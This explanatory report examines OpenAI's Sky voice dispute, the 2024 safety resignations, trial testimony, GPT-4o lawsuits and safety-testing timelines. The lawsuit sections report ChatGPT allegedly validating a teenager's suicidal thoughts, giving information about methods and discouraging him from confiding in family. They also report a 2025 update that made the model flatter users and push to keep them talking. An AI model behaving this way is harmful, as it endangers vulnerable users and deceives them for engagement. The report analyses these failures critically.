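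At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare the Sky voice from the GPT-4o demonstrations with the voices of Johansson and about 600 other professional actresses. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were. But Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell often scored even higher, according to NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024).

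The laboratory estimated that both voices came from vocal tracts (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) of the same length. But it found Sky slightly higher and less breathy than Johansson, and more expressive than she was even in *Her*. Visar Berisha, who led the analysis, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

This result fits DeepMedia's. A voice-matching test checks for signs that two recordings come from the same person, so two people can sound very alike and still fail it. Listeners who thought they heard Johansson in Sky's voice were therefore noticing a real resemblance, even if the voice wasn't hers.

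### How likely an accidental likeness is

The 98% figure gives a rough idea of how likely the resemblance was to happen by accident. About 12 of the 600 actresses, or 2%, were closer to Sky than Johansson was. If a similar share of actresses would sound as close to Johansson as Sky does, OpenAI would have had about a 2% chance of ending up with such a likeness by picking one woman's voice at random.

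OpenAI wasn't picking at random, though, because it wanted a warm and charismatic voice. The agent said the name Sky was meant to suggest a cool, airy sound. Jang thought Sky sounded nothing like Johansson but acknowledged that both voices were breathy and husky. If only a fifth of the available voices suited OpenAI, and that fifth included all the ones most like Johansson's, the chance would rise to 10%. The makers of *Her* may have chosen Johansson for the same qualities, since they also needed a voice that people would enjoy hearing all day.

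A 10% chance is low enough to make the likeness some evidence of intent, because a company looking for a Johansson soundalike would almost certainly have found one. But a company trying to imitate her should have produced a voice closer to hers than to those of two actresses whom nobody accused it of copying. Together with the casting records, this makes an accident or a shared taste seem more likely than a plan to imitate her.

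The records don't quite rule out that the film influenced Sky. Altman called *Her* his favourite science fiction film the same month OpenAI released the voice, according to Fortune (2024). NPR noted that nobody outside the company knew whether he had privately told the casting team to use Johansson as an inspiration. OpenAI said he had left the casting to Murati, who told NPR that she had to listen to Johansson's voice after people made the comparison. If both accounts are true, Murati can't have chosen Sky for its resemblance to Johansson.

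The early casting date also doesn't account for everything OpenAI did later. The company said its voice actors had done additional work for GPT-4o's new voice capabilities. It also chose Sky over four other voices to demonstrate the model, after Johansson had refused to take part and at least one newspaper had noticed the likeness.

### Why the "her" post still matters

Altman's post concerns how OpenAI promoted the voice, not how it cast the actress. OpenAI could have hired her in good faith, then noticed that she sounded like Johansson and taken advantage of the resemblance.

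The post could have been innocent. *Her* is about a computer that holds natural spoken conversations, and GPT-4o had just shown that ability in public. Anyone who admired the film might have made the comparison whatever the voice sounded like. Altman had praised the film as "incredibly prophetic" about how people would use AI, without mentioning its lead actress.

But Altman had asked Johansson to reconsider only three days earlier. He must have known that the post would make people think of her, and he knew that she had not agreed to be associated with the product. Others did make the connection. The next day Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, joked that the "killer app" of large language models was Scarlett Johansson, in a post quoted in thezvi's *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*. Altman may be right that OpenAI did not cast the voice to sound like her, but he helped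 create the impression that it had.

Altman's post could also have mattered in court. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, compared the case to the singer Bette Midler's 1980s lawsuit against Ford. Ford had hired an impersonator after Midler refused to let it use her voice in advertisements, and an appeals court ruled for her. The timing was better for OpenAI, which hired its actress before it asked Johansson. But Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against the company. If OpenAI had never wanted Sky to sound like her, he asked, "Why are you reaching out to her two days before?"

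OpenAI's answer was that it wanted Johansson as an extra voice, but a jury might not have believed it. Android Authority (2024) reported that lawyers thought she might still have a case after the casting records came out.

### No reported lawsuit

No lawsuit seems to have followed. All-In Predictions, a website that checks forecasts made on a podcast, found no report of a suit or settlement up to late 2025. It is a minor source, but a lawsuit would have been major news, and TechRadar's August 2026 account mentions only the lawyers' letters and the withdrawal of the voice.

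Johansson had shown she was willing to take on large companies by suing Disney in 2021. But she had already got OpenAI to stop using the voice by the time she published her statement. The dispute never went to trial, so OpenAI didn't have to hand over its internal messages, and no one has independently checked what Altman told the people choosing the voices.

In July 2024 Johansson told The New York Times that voicing ChatGPT would have gone against her "core values", as quoted in The News International's *Scarlett Johansson explains why she turned down OpenAI's chatbot job offer*. Asked in the same interview whether Altman would make a good film villain, she said he might, "maybe with a robotic arm". Members of Congress had by then called on her to testify, according to Berger's *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* (2024).

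In January 2026, Johansson was one of about 800 supporters of the campaign "Stealing Isn't Innovation", according to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*. The campaign objects to companies training AI on copyrighted work without permission or payment, according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026). Her complaint about Sky was different, but both concern consent.

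### Why it cannot explain the resignations

Leike and Sutskever had both announced their resignations by the evening of 14 May, the day before OpenAI says it began discussing Sky with Johansson's team and six days before her public statement. Neither man could have given the dispute as his reason for leaving, because it had not yet begun.

They could have objected to Sky privately before then, but the voice had been in ChatGPT for nearly eight months and neither man is on record as having complained about it. Jang's "tight tent" also makes it unlikely that Leike knew much about the casting, and even less likely that he knew about Altman's offers to Johansson. On 17 May, when the likeness was already a popular joke, Leike published his reasons for resigning and said nothing about voices or consent.

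Johansson was worried about a company using a person's likeness without permission, which also had little to do with his work. The future systems his team studied would be just as dangerous with a voice nobody recognised.

Sky's flirtatious manner was the closest the affair came to a safety issue. Berisha warned that people might become addicted to talking with such assistants. Jang and a film director hired by OpenAI had prepared a gentle refusal for users who asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, in which it called itself "a cheerleader, not a participant" in matters of the heart. Murati, however, told NPR that the demonstrated banter was "not preset" and depended on how people spoke to the model. Someone could reasonably have criticised OpenAI for demonstrating a more seductive product than it had planned, but no one has reported that Leike or Sutskever did.

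The voice seems to have been a secondary issue that month, even inside OpenAI. At the weekly staff meeting on 22 May, Altman and two other executives answered questions about the exit contracts. Citing a person familiar with the meeting, Bloomberg's *OpenAI leaders address staff concerns over equity, Scarlett Johansson* (2024) reports that Murati "briefly" explained how the company had chosen the voices.

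### The case for a common pattern

Several journalists nevertheless saw the voice and the resignations as products of the same culture. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* made the case most forcefully, arguing that since Altman's return OpenAI had been about "winning at all costs". On this view, OpenAI was determined to upstage Google, and it went ahead without Johansson's permission for the same reason that it stopped caring about superalignment.

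Platformer published this argument before the casting records appeared, and the records undermine part of it. Platformer described OpenAI as going ahead, after Johansson declined, with a voice as similar to hers as it could get. If OpenAI had hired the other actress three months before asking Johansson, it didn't respond to her refusal by looking for a similar voice.

A weaker version of the charge of haste still holds. Altman asked for Johansson's answer on a Friday, three days before the launch and four days before Google's conference. If he was worried about Sky's resemblance to her voice, he left no time to resolve the problem, and OpenAI could have avoided the risk by demonstrating another voice. The GPT-4o safety tests were somewhat similar, in that managers also kept to the launch date while an important question was open. But if Altman only wanted an extra voice for later, he didn't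 need a reply before the launch, and his request was merely badly timed.

The charge that OpenAI lacked candour is stronger. Its post of 19 May described the casting in detail but left out Altman's offers to Johansson. The company added them on 22 May, after she had revealed them. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat* (2024) called the offers "a relevant bit of evidence that the company never shared". It reported that critics now felt they understood why the old board had called Altman "not consistently candid".

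OpenAI may have had a respectable reason for leaving its approaches to Johansson out of the original post, since it was in talks with her lawyers and a declined job offer is normally private. But anyone reading the post to find out whether the likeness was deliberate would have wanted to know that Altman had first asked Johansson for her own voice. The omission made OpenAI's account look much more straightforward than it was.

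That resembles what some insiders had said about Altman. One of Vox's sources described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes", in a report that DesPardes republished as *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*. Murati later testified that he said opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But those complaints were about what Altman told his colleagues. The incomplete blog post about Johansson makes them slightly easier for an outsider to believe, but it can't have reduced the two safety leaders' trust in him before they resigned, because they had already left.

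The timing probably made the voice dispute and the resignations seem more closely connected than they were. *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) listed the dispute with the exit contracts and the computing power that the superalignment team never received. Of these, Leike had complained only about the shortage of computing power. Goldman acknowledged that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear, but she found it hard to believe that the tone he set had nothing to do with them.

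Sky is poor evidence for her view of the tone, though she may be right. Hiring an actress who sounded nothing like Johansson would not have given Leike's team the chips OpenAI had promised it, or given Sutskever a settled role at the company. OpenAI could also have delivered all the chips and still hired the same actress.

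## Court testimony and lawsuits about OpenAI's launches

Court cases have added to what insiders told reporters. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift from a nonprofit to a profit-making business went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Since August 2025, families have also been suing OpenAI over deaths and mental harm that they blame on GPT-4o. Their lawyers link the harm to the hurried tests of May 2024, and they link those tests to the resignations.

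Trial testimony usually deserves more weight than a complaint because the other side's lawyers can question witnesses, who commit a crime if they knowingly lie under oath. A complaint only sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed in the first of the GPT-4o cases, Jay Edelson and the family's other lawyers alleged everything beyond the family's own experience "upon information and belief", meaning they thought it was true but did not know it first-hand. A judge who lets such a case go ahead has not found that the allegations are true.

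Some of Musk's witnesses, though under oath, were repeating what colleagues had told them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury to treat recorded depositions like live testimony, but not to treat lawyers' questions and statements as facts, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### A safety researcher on the shift to products

Rosie Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control too much of it. Musk's lawyers called her to testify, and she said that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Business Insider's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, adds that the company moved away from the long-term safety work that had attracted her.

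Campbell, who worked on a different team from Leike, gave the trial testimony that came closest to his complaint. The gradual change Campbell described supports the symptom reading, but Campbell does not link it to GPT-4o or to either resignation in either report.

She also conceded that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. These concessions make her a little more believable because they hurt the side that had called her. Musk testified that a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk and that xAI has the same problem.

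The Mendocino Voice reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and also disband the superalignment team. The date for the superalignment team appears to be wrong, because Bloomberg had reported the end of that team on 17 May 2024. Business Insider wrote only that both teams were "eventually" eliminated, so the local reporter may have confused two events, or Campbell may have misremembered. The May date is much better supported. The date matters because if the team had survived until December, its break-up could hardly have been a reason for Leike to leave.

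In response, OpenAI's lawyers called Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on the company's board. He testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so he did not see that spring's events from inside the company. The number of safety staff also doesn't show how much computing power they got or whether they could delay a launch.

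Altman argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. On that view, products pay for safety work. Campbell accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI needs a lot of computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike might have sided with Altman on this point, since his team had wanted far more computing power than it got.

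### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

Murati gave the most specific evidence about a launch. In a video deposition, she testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, because Sutskever's 2023 memo describes what seems to be the same conversation. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman, also accused him of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. She described a "culture of lying and culture of deceit".

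Three people have made this accusation, but all three accounts may come from Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had heard the story from her, and McCauley was on the board that received his memo. Murati's testimony is still stronger evidence than the memo, because she was describing what Altman had said to her.

It is less clear whether the model skipped the review. TokenFeed, which publishes machine-written news summaries, says Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. TokenFeed is a poor source, but if it is right, Altman's statement did not lead to an unreviewed launch.

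Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about a hypothetical case, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did either of these things.

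Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Murati agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023, Khaleej Times reported. She now runs a rival AI company, which gives her some interest in how OpenAI looks.

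### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 test in India

Complaints about launches go back to 2022. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without communicating with the board. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. Helen Toner testified that the safety of ChatGPT was not the board's main worry.

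Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, which described a more direct failure of review. According to the magazine, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without clearance from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The magazine's account is not sworn evidence, but its reporters drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

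Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the joint board's processes in 2021 to review models before their first release, and that they used those processes on GPT-4. Both accounts could be true if the review came after the test in India. Semafor reported in 2023 that Microsoft did not at first reveal that it had tested its chatbot in India.

The Indian test is weak evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, though it does show that a commercial partner could ignore the review. All these episodes happened before GPT-4o, the latest in autumn 2023, so they fit a long-running problem much better than a sudden change in May 2024. But most of the testimony was about whether Altman told the truth, which only partly concerns products.

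### Why Musk lost

Musk lost on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late. A nine-member jury reached a unanimous advisory decision in less than two hours, and the judge accepted it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission (Fortune, 2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, and he had filed four years after his last contribution. He claimed breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Because the jury found these claims were filed too late, it didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

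The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI neglected safety, and a verdict for Musk wouldn't have either, because the legal question was what OpenAI had done with a charity's money and purpose. The testimony is no stronger or weaker as evidence than it was before the verdict.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, aged 16, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

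The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed several more complaints in November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. A suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut followed in December, according to Fortune (2025). Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice. Florida has also sued under its consumer protection law, and the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in that case that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies.

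The plaintiffs make largely the same allegations about May 2024. They say Altman learned that Google was about to present a new version of its Gemini model and moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before, leaving a week for tests that should have taken months. The Raines' lawyers wrote that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). PPC Land summarises their complaint as alleging that safety researchers resigned "following the rushed launch", with Sutskever leaving the day after the launch.

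Most of this probably comes from press reports that were already public:

| Allegation | Probable source | How it compares with that source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI chose the date to beat Google | The Journal and Fortune in 2024 | Matches |
| A week replaced months of testing | The Post in 2024 | The week covered the final tests; outside testing began in early March |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Fortune in 2024 | Fortune's source said that Murati refused them |
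| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the model was safe | One anonymous employee, in the Post | Matches |
| Safety researchers resigned after the launch | The public announcements and Leike's thread | The order is right, but neither man gave the launch as his reason |

Tech Policy Press traces the party allegation to the Post and also reports the suit's claim that Altman personally overruled safety staff. He may well have set the date that Murati refused to move. But no witness or document made public so far shows that he turned the testers down himself, so if the lawyers have one, it would be new evidence.

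The Raines' lawyers also allege that OpenAI originally scheduled the release for late 2024, according to Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege*. If true, this would mean that Altman brought the launch forward by months. The insiders who spoke to reporters in 2024 described a fixed date and too little time, but not a change that large. Outside testers finished in late June, which would suit a summer launch better than one at the end of the year.

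Later complaints also use material from the trial. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines Leike's line about "shiny products" with Sutskever's and Murati's accusations against Altman. Those accusations concern events in 2023 and earlier, so they can't show what happened to GPT-4o's tests. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the party quotation. Because the lawsuits rely on the same few people, their growing number can make the evidence about the launch look stronger than it is.

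In their complaints, the plaintiffs imply that the resignations show the launch was dangerous, but neither Leike nor Sutskever is on record warning that GPT-4o would harm lonely or suicidal users.

OpenAI offered its sympathy to the Raines and said it was reviewing their complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That supports the claim that the product had a fault, but doesn't connect the fault to the launch date. Since 2024, the company has publicly maintained that it did not cut corners on the tests.

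As of late 2026, no court seems to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly. If one of the cases reaches trial, the plaintiffs may obtain the test schedules and internal messages that reporters never saw.

### Would longer tests have found the faults?

Much of the criticism of GPT-4o is about flattery and emotional dependence, and some of that behaviour didn't exist in May 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They found that updates in March and April 2025 had made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Longer testing in 2024 could not have found a fault that these updates introduced. OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked when it trained the April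 version.

The updates don't explain all of the harm claimed in the lawsuits, though. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT was already responding badly to his suicidal thoughts in December 2024. The first update came out in late March 2025, and he died on 11 April, two weeks before the second.

They also blame two changes to the instructions OpenAI gave the model. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* alleges that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm, and told it instead to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". It alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules again on 12 February 2025.

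Longer tests might not have helped here either, because a model that stayed in the conversation would have been following its instructions. Testers would have had to challenge the policy itself. OpenAI may have had a decent reason for that policy, since a blunt refusal may leave someone in distress feeling rejected.

Another family makes a similar allegation in a suit over a death involving drugs. Their son asked ChatGPT about combining substances, and a screenshot from April 2024 shows it refusing to answer a question about recreational drugs. The family alleges that it stopped refusing after GPT-4o launched, according to PPC Land. If so, the fault was present at launch, and a tester could have found it in minutes by asking the old and new models the same questions. OpenAI needed someone to ask those questions and managers willing to act on the answers more than it needed extra weeks of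 testing.

The Preparedness Framework tests covered catastrophic risks, not faults like these. The closest category was persuasion, because a chatbot that can change a stranger's vote might also strengthen a vulnerable person's delusions. Given another month, the preparedness team would probably have spent it rechecking its existing tests.

Some faults take time to find. Safeguards that fail only in long conversations will pass a test made up of single questions, and dependence can take weeks to develop. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a study that could not have fitted into the nine days before the launch. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, while voice mode, which had prompted the research, made no difference.

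Even a study of that size could easily miss rare cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If *n* people take part in a study and each has that chance of showing such signs, the probability of seeing at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.0007)^*n*.

A study of 100 people would have about a 7% chance of including at least one case, and a study of 981 would have about a 50% chance. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 4,300 people, and showing that the chatbot had caused anything would take many more. The estimate dates from after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the safer GPT-5, so the rate may have been higher before.

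Testers can play the part of a user in distress instead of waiting for rare cases to occur. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, did something like this in 2020, when she asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI still lacked one when it released the April 2025 update.

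Longer tests of the kind OpenAI was running in May 2024 would therefore probably have missed most of these faults. Different tests could have found some of them, and OpenAI had enough warning to know what to look for. But finding a fault would not have guaranteed a fix. When psychiatrists at Stanford University examined GPT-5 in October 2025, they judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. By then OpenAI had been working on the problem for months, so a few extra weeks in spring 2024 would not have solved it.

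The April 2025 update is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than the argument over test length. The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried the new version before its release and warned that it felt wrong because it flattered users too much and pushed too hard to keep them talking. But in trials, users had preferred it and were more likely to come back the next day. Managers released it, then withdrew it within days when users complained.

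In that case, staff found the problem in time and managers overrode them. It happened eleven months after Leike left, so it can't have influenced him. But Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, and that this was "controversial at the time". That was more than a year before GPT-4o. It fits Leike's complaint that safety had been losing priority for years, although nobody has reported that he objected to the tracking.

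## Other rushed launches and other departures compared

Leike and Sutskever were two of many people who left OpenAI in 2024, and GPT-4o wasn't the only model the company launched in a hurry. If rushed launches make safety staff resign, departures should cluster after them. A longer shift towards products should instead produce departures that are spread out, with most of the people leaving complaining about that shift. The dates fit the longer shift better, but only some of those who left complained about it.

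### Who left and what they said

The table lists the best-known departures other than Leike's and Sutskever's. It includes a few people who didn't work on safety but left close to a launch or criticised the company's commercial plans.

| Date | Who | Nearest launch | Reason or complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | William Saunders, research engineer | GPT-4o, three months later | Rushed safety work to meet a "shipping date" |
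| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, superalignment team | GPT-4o, the next month | OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | GPT-4o, the next month | He had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders |
| May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger, policy researcher | GPT-4o, the same month | She later objected to plans to end the nonprofit's control |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, co-founder | Voice Mode, at the end of July | He wanted to do safety research and technical work |
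| 25 September 2024 | Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, executives | o1, 13 days earlier | Murati felt it was the right time |
| 23 October 2024 | Miles Brundage, head of AGI Readiness | o1, six weeks earlier | He wanted independence and freedom to publish; OpenAI broke up his team as he left |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, safety lead | o1, two months earlier | She later joined Murati's new company |
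| April 2025 | The official in charge of catastrophic risk | o3, the same month | Stepped down from the post |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | Advertising in ChatGPT | She feared that advertising would lead OpenAI to break its own rules |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, safety team | GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had just held back | The pace of launches and the company's culture |

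Saunders left too early for GPT-4o to have been the cause. Kokotajlo left in April, when the preparedness team was already worried about its schedule, but he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and wished he had left then. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats in that crisis, which he said "sort of sealed the deal".

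In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, gave The New York Times only one specific example of recklessness. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how thin this evidence was, though the confidentiality agreements may explain why.

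Kokotajlo's choice of example is some evidence that GPT-4o did not trigger the resignations. Three weeks after its launch, when he wanted to show that OpenAI was reckless, he named an older model and another company's product. However, he had left before GPT-4o came out and may not have known about its tests until the Washington Post described them in July.

Several of the other departures don't support the "safety versus products" account. Schulman gave a good reason for joining Anthropic, but it included no accusation against OpenAI. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Suchir Balaji, another researcher who left in 2024, accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models.

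Hitzig objected to OpenAI's commercial incentives rather than to rushed tests, so longer testing would not resolve her complaint. She wrote that OpenAI was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. That is close to what Leike said about priorities.

### Nearly half of the long-term safety staff

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on the long-term safety of AGI and that only about 16 were left. Nearly half had gone within months. He called it a slow and steady exodus and said it wasn't coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

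The published names roughly match Kokotajlo's figure, if he counted them all among the 30. Goldman listed eight people who had left after Leike and Sutskever, including Schulman. Leike, Sutskever, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner bring the total to 13.

Ordinary turnover would not explain a loss of this size. If a fifth of staff normally leave each year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, not 14. The break-up of the superalignment team in May probably accounts for some of the difference, since researchers often leave when a company dissolves their team. Other researchers stayed and moved to teams where they could do similar work.

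The estimate has other weaknesses. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably relied on friends who were still there. Somebody else might also have drawn the boundary of "AGI safety" differently. He admitted he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for it.

Kokotajlo's estimate covered only the safety researchers who worked on AGI. In October, Kahn and colleagues wrote, without that qualification, that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned. OpenAI also had staff who worked on the safety of its current models, and the estimate didn't include them.

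The steady loss of people who were "individually giving up" is what we would expect if the launch was a symptom of existing problems. If the launch had triggered the departures, more people would probably have left at once and mentioned it.

### How long testers had with each model

Comparing departures with rushed launches requires knowing which launches were rushed. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect figures on how long outside testers had access to models, drawing on system cards and testers' reports. The table combines some of these figures with others from news reports.

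| Model | Launch | Testers | Time before launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Testers in general | Six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red teamers, on successive versions | About ten weeks |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's safety staff, on the finished model | A week to nine days |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | Six days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Seven days |
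| o3 | April 2025 | Some testers | Less than a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | Eight days |

The figures for GPT-4 and for the hurried o3 testers come from the Financial Times report of April 2025, which *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reposted. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Most of the later schedules in the table would have ended before testers found them.

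The week for GPT-4o covers only the last stage of its testing, so the time spent on outside red teaming is a fairer comparison. That fell from about six months for GPT-4 to ten weeks for GPT-4o.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the center never had the version OpenAI released. The preparedness team, by contrast, had the finished GPT-4o for about a week. A tester might reasonably prefer several months with an unfinished model, but a week with the finished one is also useful.

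METR's rows are the easiest to compare because the tester is the same. Its testing time rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, and it first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. So OpenAI did not cut testing time with every launch. The two o3 figures also show how much the time could vary between testers of the same model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. After six days with o1-preview, METR found it no more capable than the best public models but could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities. But longer access may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

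OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation could explain shorter tests of known dangers, but it helps less in discovering abilities nobody has thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that such discoveries take time.

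The number of days alone doesn't measure how thorough the testing was. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had cut back on a more demanding kind of test. The company had promised to train special versions of its models for misuse, for example on data about viruses, to see how dangerous they could become, but it had done so only to a limited extent and with an older model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned that the company could be underestimating its models' worst risks.

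OpenAI's competitors were no more generous with testing time. Anthropic gave outside testers one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In February 2026, it gave Britain's AI Security Institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because proper experiments would have taken too long.

Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic, which also gave outside testers very little time. We can't infer from this how long Anthropic's own staff had for testing, or what the two men expected when they joined. But it makes short testing windows a poor explanation for preferring Anthropic to OpenAI. A difference in priorities or in computing power for safety research would explain that better.

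### The dispute over o1

OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024, four months after GPT-4o. The model was better at reasoning and mathematics, so it was a bigger step towards the systems that worried the superalignment team. One source told Kahn and colleagues that some staff thought o1 was too inconsistent in its performance and not safe enough to release.

According to that source, Altman pushed to release o1 almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and he wanted to show investors that it was still ahead. Many of the teams under Murati objected but lost the argument. Weeks after the release, staff were still working to make the model's answers safer and more helpful, which they would normally finish before a release.

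OpenAI answered through two members of its board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. They said the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that the company had delivered o1 safely. Kolter had joined the board the month before, so he could at least have followed this launch. Their statement didn't deny that staff had objected. The company had also released only a less capable preview and a smaller version, as a cautious company might do with a model that wasn't quite ready.

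The departures that followed seem to support the view that a rushed launch can trigger resignations. Murati left 13 days after o1 launched, along with McGrew and Zoph, who had run the team still refining the model. If the account of the dispute is right, Murati's teams had just lost an argument about a rushed launch. She was far more directly involved in that dispute than Sutskever can have been in GPT-4o.

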